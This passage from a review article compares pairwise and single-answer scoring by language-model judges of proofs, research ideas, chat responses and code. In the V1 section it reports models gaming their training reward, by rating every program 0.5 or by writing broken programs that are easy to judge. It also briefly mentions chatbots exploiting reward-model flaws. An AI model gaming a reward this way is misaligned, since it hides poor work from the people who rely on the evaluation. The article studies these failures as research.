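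A proof that passes a check in Lean is correct, but the formal statement may not express what the mathematician meant. Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues excluded passed Lean but solved the wrong problem. One set a quantity to zero, which made the equation trivial. The written statement allowed this by mistake. In tests with planted errors, *Algebraic World Model* (2026) found that Lean and an added audit caught all 12 invalid proofs but missed all 18 errors in the rules of the model being studied and all six theorems about the wrong goal or version.

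Translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean can also cause correct proofs to fail. *LeanSide* (2026) checked 137 natural-language proofs. It rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete one, but reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and marked another four as incomplete.

A result from Lean is not evidence for or against the strong claim, because the software supplies the standard. But models often decide whether a formal statement matches the original, which is a judgement about a single item. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combined a model's review with numerical tests and a check for statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold. On three datasets, this combination accepted a smaller share of incorrect statements than any other method they tested.

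## Judging research ideas that have no answer key

Reviewers of a research idea have no reference solution or tests to check it against, and its value may become clear only after months of experiments. Researchers who study how well models judge ideas therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Most check whether the model agrees with experts who read the same proposal. Others check whether it can predict which idea will attract more citations, or which one worked better when tried. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

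### Where the preference for comparison came from

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made an influential early case for comparing ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics and needed a way to find the few good ones. To choose a method, they collected 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' scores and the acceptance decisions.

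Models were poorly calibrated when asked to predict the scores or decisions directly. The researchers then rewrote the papers as project proposals and asked the models which of two papers had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

Poorly calibrated scores can still rank ideas well, though. A fair test of the format would rank the ideas by their direct scores and compare that ranking with the pairwise choices.

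Si and colleagues did something close to this with new ideas. They first built a ranking system from Claude's comparisons, using a Swiss tournament like the one in V1. After five rounds on the ICLR papers, the ten highest-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.42, and the ten lowest-ranked had 4.69. They then recruited 79 researchers to review new ideas, some written by people and some by the model, and tested whether each judge could tell the best-reviewed quarter of ideas from the worst-reviewed quarter.

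| Judge | Scoring each idea | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. All four figures are multiples of 1/60, so the test probably had about 60 ideas. If so, Claude got one more idea right by comparing, and GPT-4o got three fewer.

Claude may have seen some of the ICLR papers in training, since they had been public for months before its release, and this could partly explain why its accuracy fell from 71.4%. But new ideas are also harder for people to judge. Consistency between human reviewers, as the researchers measured it, was 71.9% for ICLR 2024 and 56.1% for the new ideas.

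One of the researchers also picked the 49 best model-written ideas by hand. Only 17 of them were among the tournament's top 49, and reviewers tended to score the hand-picked set higher on every measure. The paper had adopted pairwise ranking, but it found that the method hardly worked on new ideas and warned against relying on language models to evaluate them.

### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

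*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger tournament. Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several Gemini-based agents work on a research goal set by a scientist. Some agents write and criticise hypotheses, a Ranking agent compares them, and an Evolution agent rewrites them. Having the Ranking agent stage a scientific debate between two hypotheses improved the rankings and reduced position bias.

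The results of the comparisons update each hypothesis's Elo rating, a system that chess organisations use for players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and after the match A's rating becomes

R_A + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and both hypotheses start at 1,200. The winner rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. If the winner had started at 1,400, it would have had an expected score of 0.76 and gained only 8 points.

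Elo's expected score is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so Elo ratings also lack a zero point. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner without changing the total. If every hypothesis starts at 1,200, the average stays at 1,200 no matter how good the hypotheses are.

Gottweis and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that higher ratings mean better hypotheses. They collected tournaments for 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by when Co-Scientist produced them. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. Seven biomedical experts also set 15 difficult goals and gave their own "best guess" answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually had higher ratings than the experts' answers and those of other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

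These results show that the later hypotheses beat the earlier ones according to the system's own judge. The system also feeds information about winning and losing hypotheses back to the agents that write new ones. Gottweis and colleagues note that the agents do not optimise the rating directly, but this feedback could raise ratings even if the judge favoured polish over substance.

Independent evidence comes from experts who rated hypotheses for 11 open biomedical problems without knowing which system had written them. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received the highest average ratings for novelty and impact, and the experts preferred them overall. Laboratory tests also supported some of its proposals, including drugs that killed leukaemia cells in a dish. In another test, the system proposed an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species, and this matched what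 a research group had discovered but not yet published.

So the system can produce good hypotheses, at least when experts help steer it and choose among them. But these tests don't show that a hypothesis rated 1,500 is more likely to work than one rated 1,300. To find out, a laboratory would have to test low-rated hypotheses as well as high-rated ones.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a later paper on a biology system, makes a more modest claim for its ratings. A language model compares hypotheses on four criteria, including novelty and how specific the proposed mechanism is, and the system tests the top four in each round against patient data. The paper presents the Elo ratings only as relative preferences within a round, for deciding what to test first.

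### Two formats on the same safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested comparison and separate scoring on the same proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

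Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy.

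None of the 19 models tested came close to 77%. Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the right proposal 60% of the time when it compared two. When it scored each proposal alone, the right one got the higher score 58% of the time. With less reasoning effort, it got 48% by comparing and 46% by scoring.

The difference between 60% and 58% amounts to about two pairs. The standard error of a 60% result on 92 pairs is

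√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051,

or about 5 percentage points. Both formats used the same pairs, so the uncertainty in the gap depends on how often their verdicts differ. Suppose they differ on 20 pairs, and comparison is right on 11 of those and scoring on 9. The standard error of the gap is then about √20 / 92, again about 5 points. At that rate of disagreement, it would take roughly 2,200 pairs to reduce the standard error to 1 point. The real uncertainty is larger still, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

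The comparison format also had the advantage of more computation, since each verdict averaged predictions over both orders of the proposals, with and without the question that had prompted them. In the separate format, the model gave scores to two decimal places, which made ties less likely than in the many earlier studies that used whole numbers. The two formats performed almost equally, as one would expect if ties cause much of the usual gap, but the test is too small to prove that they do.

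It is also unclear how much ability the models have in either format. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual range was 41% to 60%. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both formats, which suggests that its result is not pure luck. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remained after the researchers removed the four most frequent proposals.

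For at least one model, changing the instructions made more difference than changing the format. Claude Opus 5 was right 51% of the time when it had to predict a particular researcher's scores and 62% when it gave its own opinion. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the models got only about three more right.

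The experts reached 77% agreement without relying on direct comparison. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and each preference came from the difference between an expert's separate scores. To check these preferences, the researchers took a score for each proposal from someone outside the original discussion, often a different person for each proposal. The experts' separate scores therefore agreed with one another more often than the best model's direct comparisons did with them. The researchers had selected pairs with large differences, which made agreement easier, but the models judged the same pairs.

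### Expert votes and "both bad"

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) gives more precise results from a larger data set of more than 6,000 comparisons by 105 computer scientists. They compared proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The proposals came from 14 language models and five designs of research agent, all working from the same paper titles and abstracts.

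The researchers then had 14 models judge the same pairs. The next table shows how often four of them agreed with the experts, with half credit when the experts declared a tie. Random guessing would score 51% to 52%.

| Quality judged | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 72.6% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 59.5% |
| Novelty | 68.5% | 66.0% | 61.8% | 60.0% |
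| Feasibility | 64.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| Significance | 65.7% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| Specificity | 67.6% | 69.3% | 65.3% | 58.8% |

With 6,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 0.6 points, so these judges are clearly better than chance. They did worst on feasibility, which depends on noticing practical obstacles that a fluent proposal may leave out.

The paper reports two measures of expert agreement that are hard to reconcile. Experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha for the same judgements was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two options are equally common, 57% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.14. So 56.8% is not a safe ceiling to measure the models against, or good evidence that the best judge outperformed the experts.

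The pairs on which Gemini scored 72.6% were probably easier than the safety proposals on which Fable 5 scored 60%, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In *Ideation Arena*, the highest-rated system had an Elo rating of 1,294 and the lowest 675. A gap that large means experts would prefer the higher-rated system's proposal about 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that low-ranked systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal, and that the experts' ratings of overall quality closely followed their ratings of specificity. A judge could therefore get many pairs right by picking the more detailed write-up. This shortcut would have helped much less with the safety proposals, which all came from one system and had the same format.

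The experts and the model judges also tended to favor longer proposals. When two systems had similar ratings, the experts chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time and the model judges 58.9%.

The experts could also vote "both bad", which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this vote, so the main analysis counted it as a draw and lost the information that both proposals were poor.

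Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that added an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality. Each "both bad" vote became two losses to this anchor, one for each real proposal. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for overall quality. "Both bad" votes were rare, averaging 0.4% of comparisons for the six top-ranked systems and 4.5% for the six lowest. The anchor still adds a line between acceptable and unacceptable proposals.

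The model judges could answer only with a win, a loss or a tie, so the benchmark tested whether they preferred the same proposals as the experts, but not whether they would have rejected the same ones.

### Predicting which idea will work better

Experimental results are a more objective standard than expert votes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of machine-learning methods collected from public leaderboards. For each pair, a model read a research goal and descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and predicted which method had scored higher on the benchmark.

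Mule and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times, so that position bias wouldn't inflate the results. Independent coin flips would succeed 25% of the time under this rule, and GPT-5 reached 61.1%. Its accuracy on a single order could be anywhere from 61%, if it always gave the same answer in both orders, to 81%, if every failure came from contradicting itself. Its result therefore can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 60% on the safety proposals.

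The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,600 pairs. They tested the models on language-processing benchmarks like those in the training data and on newer benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

| Model | Language benchmarks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
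| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Training tripled the small model's accuracy on language benchmarks and put it 16 points ahead of GPT-5. In other fields, the version that named the winner without reasoning first lost this lead, and the version that reasoned first was only 3 points ahead. The researchers kept the training and test ideas separate, but took both from the same collection of leaderboards and from similar years. The model may have learned which kinds of method usually win on language tasks, which is useful, but much of that knowledge doesn't carry over to other fields.

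Some of it carried over to 1,750 pairs that another research group had collected, where the version trained to reason was right 67.5% of the time. But its written reasons often shrank to superficial remarks during training. For example, it might prefer an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

Mule and colleagues did not have the models score ideas one at a time, so their results can't show whether comparison helped. An idea can also win a comparison without succeeding, since the better of two methods at the bottom of a leaderboard still wins. Deciding whether an idea is worth testing still requires judging whether it meets a threshold.

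### Approving weak proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to read research proposals one at a time and judge whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, leaving out the results. They counted a proposal as sound if reviewers had given the paper a high average score for soundness, and as weak if the average was low.

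With a standard prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When they were instructed to assume low soundness unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which Naik and colleagues used for proofs. The last column shows what the same error rates would produce if only 10% of proposals were sound.

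| Judge and prompt | Sound approved | Weak approved | Balanced accuracy | Approvals that are sound, if 10% of proposals are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 59% | 12% |
| Average of 12, harsher | 36.2% | 19.9% | 58% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 63% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsher | 66.4% | 27.8% | 69% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 70% | 19% |
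| GPT-5.4, harsher | 0% | 0% | 50% | no approvals |

On average, the harsher prompt made the models stricter but no better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. Its effect on individual models was hard to predict. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, while GPT-5.4, the best judge under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the harsher one.

If a judge sees one sound and one weak proposal separately, and a coin flip settles equal verdicts, its chance of choosing the sound one equals its balanced accuracy. The average model would therefore choose correctly 59% of the time under the standard prompt, and GPT-5.4 70%. These figures can't show which format is better, because the proposals and labels differ from those in the pairwise studies. But they don't suggest that models would judge research ideas much better by comparing them.

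The original reviewers had seen complete papers, including results the models didn't have. To check whether this explained the errors, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. Giving a judge access to related research papers didn't solve the problem either. A system called ScholarEval approved 65.7% of weak proposals and 73.3% of sound ones at the pass mark that best balanced its errors.

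Models can recognise a serious flaw in a single proposal. When the researchers changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This is evidence against the claim that models have no standard for judging a single idea. They seem able to catch glaring faults, but not the subtler ones that distinguish real proposals from one another.

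### Ratings in the upper middle

Ratings of hypotheses show a similar leniency. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (first released in June 2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written about research questions from the scientists' own papers. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. Three model judges rated hypotheses with the same instructions and 1-to-9 scale.

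The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. Encouraging the models to give extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Bao and colleagues also turned the separate ratings into preferences and compared them with the scientists' preferences. One judge, OpenAI's o4-mini with web research, agreed with the scientists on novelty only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time.

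Ties probably account for part of this gap, since they earned no credit and two hypotheses often received nearly identical ratings. If a fifth of the pairs had tied, breaking the ties at random would have raised the 43% to 53%. The direct comparisons also had a weakness, since the models' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the same question in logically equivalent ways.

Training on the scientists' preferences helped more than changing the format. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that gives each hypothesis its own score. Its biology version ordered pairs correctly 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They note that these rates exceed the 61% agreement between independent conference reviewers. However, those reviewers judged complete papers in other fields, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses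 better than scientists do.

### What a ranking does to novelty

Ranking papers or ideas by comparison also affects which kinds of work get chosen. A tournament like the one Si and colleagues ran on conference papers picks one winner from each pair, even when one idea is more original and the other is more likely to succeed. If the judge gives more weight to the chance of success than to originality, unusual ideas will tend to lose, and repeated selection will remove more of them.

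The preferences that Bao and colleagues collected suggest that this risk is real. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, which they rated as more feasible and more probable but less novel. Models trained only on preferences about novelty picked the more feasible of two hypotheses 41% to 49% of the time, slightly below chance. A judge trained to imitate the scientists' overall choices would learn their caution along with their knowledge.

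Model judges also rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than the ones the scientists had proposed in their papers. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' own ratings did not support this gap. The judges rated each hypothesis separately, but a tournament between human and model ideas would not cancel this bias, which would favour the model's idea in every match rather than raise both scores equally.

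One remedy is to judge novelty, feasibility and probability separately and state how much each should count. The experts in *Ideation Arena* also voted on several qualities, but their ratings of the systems on those qualities were so closely correlated (above 0.95) that the separate votes added little. Those correlations are between whole systems, though, so individual ideas from the same system could still differ in novelty and feasibility.

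### Experts, citations and experiments

The most common measure of a judge is its agreement with experts, and what that agreement means depends on who the experts are. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey knew their subject well, but they also knew that a model had written the hypotheses. The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas, even after Bao and colleagues accounted for their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. A judge that doesn't share this reluctance can score lower even if its assessment of the idea is sound.

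Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, which depends partly on how popular its topic is. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used the model SciJudge-30B to predict which of two proposals would have more impact, as measured by citations. The model's choices matched those of human annotators in 46 of 60 cases (77%), excluding ties. This agreement does not show that either the model or the annotators predicted actual citations correctly.

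Experiments come closest to showing whether an idea works, but their results also depend on how well people carry it out. A good method can fail because of a programming error or a badly chosen data set. Laboratories also rarely test the ideas they rank lowest, so they seldom learn which good ones they rejected. The leaderboard data avoid part of this problem because they include losing methods, but even those were promising enough for somebody to build, test and report.

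## Learning an absolute score from comparisons

Most of the judges that did badly at scoring single answers were general-purpose models simply prompted for a number. Their weakness could be inherent to language models or could come from how developers train and prompt them. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to score single proofs, but it needed scores from experts to train on. Preferences between two answers are much cheaper to collect, so researchers have tried using only preferences to train judges that score single answers.

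### The pairwise loss

The standard result of such training is a scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number r for a question and an answer. They then train it on pairs in which people preferred answer A to answer B. The model scores the two answers separately, and training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

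The term σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, so the loss is small when the scores assign a high probability to the actual preference.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column shows that training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order and only slightly on pairs it already ranks well. After training, the model can score a single answer on its own.

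Chatbot developers use such scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system with two reward models, one that scores each response alone and one that compares two responses. The first model's scores guide the chatbot's training. To evaluate the chatbot, the developers count wins with both models, partly because a chatbot that has learned to exploit flaws in one is less likely to exploit the other.

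### What the loss leaves free

Suppose two reward models score a right and a wrong answer to each of two questions.

| Answer | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right | 1 | 4 |
| Question 1, wrong | −1 | 2 |
| Question 2, right | 1 | −2 |
| Question 2, wrong | −1 | −4 |

Model N's scores are 3 points higher than M's on the first question and 3 points lower on the second. In both models, the right answer to each question scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, so both have a loss of 0.13 per pair and training favors neither. But with a pass mark of 0, M accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones, while N accepts both answers to the first question and rejects both answers to the second. No other pass mark would separate N's right answers from its wrong ones, because its wrong answer to the first question scores higher than its right answer to the second.

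As with Bradley–Terry strengths, the loss leaves a different offset free for each question.

The loss allows these offsets but doesn't cause them. The same network scores every question, so if it learns to give answers lower scores for contradictions, it will probably do so on every question. Its scores may therefore be comparable across questions, but only a test on answers of known quality can show this. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found scalar reward models are often poorly calibrated across questions.

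Choosing among answers to one question never exposes the problem, and neither does one common training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model write several answers to a question and converts each reward into

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the average removes the offset. Model M's rewards of 1 and −1 for the first question stay the same, and N's rewards of 4 and 2 also become 1 and −1. A reward model can therefore train another model well even if its scores can't be compared across questions.

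### Judges that reason before scoring

A scalar reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help. It also scores the answer without first writing out any reasoning. Generative judges write an assessment and then a score, and researchers can train both parts with reinforcement learning.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. For each question, it writes principles for judging the answers, uses them to critique the answers, and rates each answer from 1 to 10. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best answer the highest rating and −1 otherwise. If there is only one answer, the reward depends on whether the rating matches a known label.

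DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, or 67.5% without the principles. A scalar reward model built on the same base model, with the same data where possible, averaged 68.6%. The scalar model was better on questions with verifiable answers, at 66.7% against 59.8%, and worse on most of the others. Adding up ratings from 32 runs raised DeepSeek-GRM's average to 71.0%, and using a second model to discard the less reliable half raised it to 72.8%.

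Liu and colleagues call this judge pointwise because it gives each answer its own score. But when there are several answers, it scores them jointly in the same prompt, so the benchmark averages don't show how well it would do with each answer in a separate prompt.

J1 provides that test. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses. For chat requests, they produced the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the request. For math problems, they used a solution with a wrong final answer as the worse response.

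The pairwise version of J1 reads both answers and picks the better one. The pointwise version reads each answer in a separate prompt and scores it from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if the better answer in a pair gets the higher score, so nobody has to supply scores for individual answers. However, the prompt asks the judge to describe an ideal answer, write an example if possible, and compare the response with it. The judge therefore still makes a comparison, using a reference that it generates itself and that may be wrong.

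### The effect of counting ties

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the pointwise version did better on a strict measure, which counts the pairwise judge as right only if it picks the better answer in both orders and counts the pointwise judge's ties as errors. A pairwise judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, while a pointwise judge that guessed without ties would score 50%. The table also includes a fairer comparison, which averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives half credit for pointwise ties. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs of answers to verifiable tasks, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs.

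| Judge and test | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, average of orders | Pointwise, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

On the fairer measure, each format leads in two of the four rows, and the differences on JudgeBench are small enough to be due to chance. The formats were about equally accurate. The pointwise format's large lead with the smaller model came mostly from how the strict measure treats undecided pairs.

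The same correction makes the effect of training look smaller. Before training, the 8B model scored 42.9% on PPE Correctness in the strict pointwise test, and 25.1% of its pairs were ties. With half credit for ties it would have scored about 55.5%, so training added about 3 points rather than 11. Training mainly taught the judge to give different scores to answers it had previously scored the same.

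Repeated scoring helped the pointwise judge more than the pairwise one. On all of PPE, which also includes human preferences between chat responses, averaging 32 scores raised the 70B pointwise judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 70.0%. Much of this gain came from breaking ties, which the test counts as errors. A majority vote over 32 runs raised the pairwise judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4%. With these repeated runs, the pointwise judge was slightly ahead on verifiable tasks (74.8% against 73.7%) and slightly behind on human preferences (65.1% against 67.0%).

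### Training with groups of scores

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated scores during training as well. The judge scores each answer in a pair four times, each time without seeing the other answer. A score for the better answer gets a reward of 1 if it is above the worse answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the worse answer gets 1 only if it is below the better answer's average.

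Suppose the better answer gets 8, 7, 9 and 6, an average of 7.5, and the worse one gets 7, 5, 8 and 6, an average of 6.5. The better answer's 6 earns −1 because it is below the worse answer's average, and the worse answer's 8 earns −1 because it is above the better answer's average. The other six scores each earn 1. When annotators had marked one answer as much better, the researchers required an extra margin of one point.

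An alternative reward based directly on the Bradley–Terry probability made training collapse. This reward increased with the gap between two answers' scores, so the model kept pushing scores towards the ends of the scale even after it had ranked the answers correctly. The ordinary pairwise loss also falls as the gap between correctly ranked answers widens, so the size of the gap may reflect how long training lasted as well as how much better one answer is.

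Song and colleagues trained four kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small changes in content and is unaffected by style.

| Judge | Answers it reads | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, squared-error loss | one | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Scalar, pairwise loss | one | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM, reasons first | one | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
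| Pairwise, reasons first | two | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Replacing the scalar model with a judge that reasons added 5.5 points, while showing the reasoning judge a second answer added only 0.6 on average. Comparison led by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, but separate scoring led by 3.5 on JudgeBench. Averaging eight IRPM scores raised its accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4% and reduced ties from 8.2% to 0.5%. Ties already earned half credit, so the gain probably came partly from correcting wrong judgments.

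IRPM also takes less computation. To reward eight answers to a question, it needed eight scores, while the pairwise system it was tested against made 32 comparisons. An answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers are in the batch, and the paper presents this as making scores comparable across sets of candidates. This holds for answers to the same question, but training compares only such answers, so it doesn't determine whether scores for one question run higher than scores for another. The prompt describes what each part of the 0-to-10 scale means, which might keep such differences small, but the benchmarks can't show whether it does, because they measure only the order of answers.

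*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) tries to learn the criteria too. One model writes a rubric for each question, and a second model, the judge, scores each response separately against it. Training again requires only preferences from people. It alternates between the two models, rewarding the rubric writer for short criteria that help the judge score the preferred response higher.

Other work favours comparison. *RRC* (2026) trained a pointwise judge to reason first, then used the probability of a favourable label as the score. After reasoning, the judge assigned nearly all the probability to one label, so responses of similar quality got almost the same score. The paper therefore builds its rewards from comparisons. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss of uncertainty when judges reasoned before scoring. J1 and IRPM reduced the problem by averaging scores from several complete runs, which can follow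 different lines of reasoning.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a pairwise judge to base its verdict on specific differences between two responses. The judge outperformed every open-source reward model and leading proprietary judges on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its training examples came from prompts that kept the responses apart, to stop the judge from choosing a winner and inventing reasons afterwards.

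### Training one model to solve and judge

Singh and colleagues compared the two formats on programming problems, where tests determine which answers are right. Their V1 selection method needs no training, but they also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them at the same time. For each problem, the model writes four programs and makes four judgements. The judge therefore always trains on the kind of program the model currently writes, which worked better than training it on programs collected in advance.

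In the pairwise version, the model rates two programs in one prompt. The software rescales each rating to a number v between 0 and 1 and compares it with y, which is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails. The reward is

½ Σ I(|v − y| ≤ 0.2) · (1 − |v − y|),

where the sum covers both programs and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rating earns nothing unless it is within 0.2 of the truth. If a correct program gets 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.3, the reward is ½(0.9 + 0) = 0.45. Lowering the second rating to 0.1 doubles the reward to 0.9.

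This reward depends on more than the order of the two programs, because two correct programs should both get high ratings. The tests provide a fixed standard, which wins and losses alone do not. The method trains absolute judgements and uses the second program as context, although Singh and colleagues call it pairwise.

The 0.2 limit is one of two design features that prevent the judge from gaming the reward. Without it, the judge learned to rate every program 0.5, which earned a reward of 0.5 whether the program was right or wrong. This let the judge avoid large errors without telling programs apart. The limit prevents this by giving no reward for a rating of 0.5.

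The other problem arose when both programs in a pair could be wrong. The model could earn a high reward for judging by writing empty or obviously broken programs, which it easily rated near 0. Singh and colleagues therefore train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. This means the judge never trains on pairs in which both programs should be rejected, though such pairs are common on hard problems.

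The 0.2 limit also encourages confident verdicts over calibrated probabilities. If the model estimates a 70% chance that a program is correct, a rating of 0.7 gets no reward whatever the outcome, while a rating of 1 gets an expected reward of 0.7.

For the pointwise version, the researchers used the same model, settings and 0.2 limit but had the model rate one program at a time. After training, each model wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one using its own format. On LiveCodeBench-v5, the pairwise model solved 53.9% of the problems and the pointwise model 47.4%. The pairwise model led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and by 7.3 on CodeContests.

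The training was closely matched, but in the final test the pointwise model rated each program only once, using 16 calls. The pairwise model made 32 comparisons, so each program received four ratings on average. Averaging repeated scores considerably improved both J1 and IRPM, but Singh and colleagues did not test this with their pointwise model.

Each model also judged its own programs, and the pairwise model wrote better ones. On CodeContests, its success rate on single attempts was about 6 points higher than the pointwise model's, which could account for most of its 7.3-point lead. Training with comparisons therefore seems to have helped the model write programs, but the test doesn't show how much it helped the model choose among them. Having both models rate the same programs the same number of times would show that.

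In all three studies that trained both formats on the same data, comparison did better overall. Its lead was under 1 point for J1 after 32 runs and for IRPM, and 6.5 to 7.3 points for V1. V1's lead may be larger because side-by-side checks help more with programs than with the mixed questions in the other two studies, or because of the extra ratings and better programs. The small gaps in J1 and IRPM are evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unable to score answers alone. However, these studies measure success by how well a model orders or selects answers, so they don't establish that a score of 8 means the same thing for every question.

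### Learning from citations

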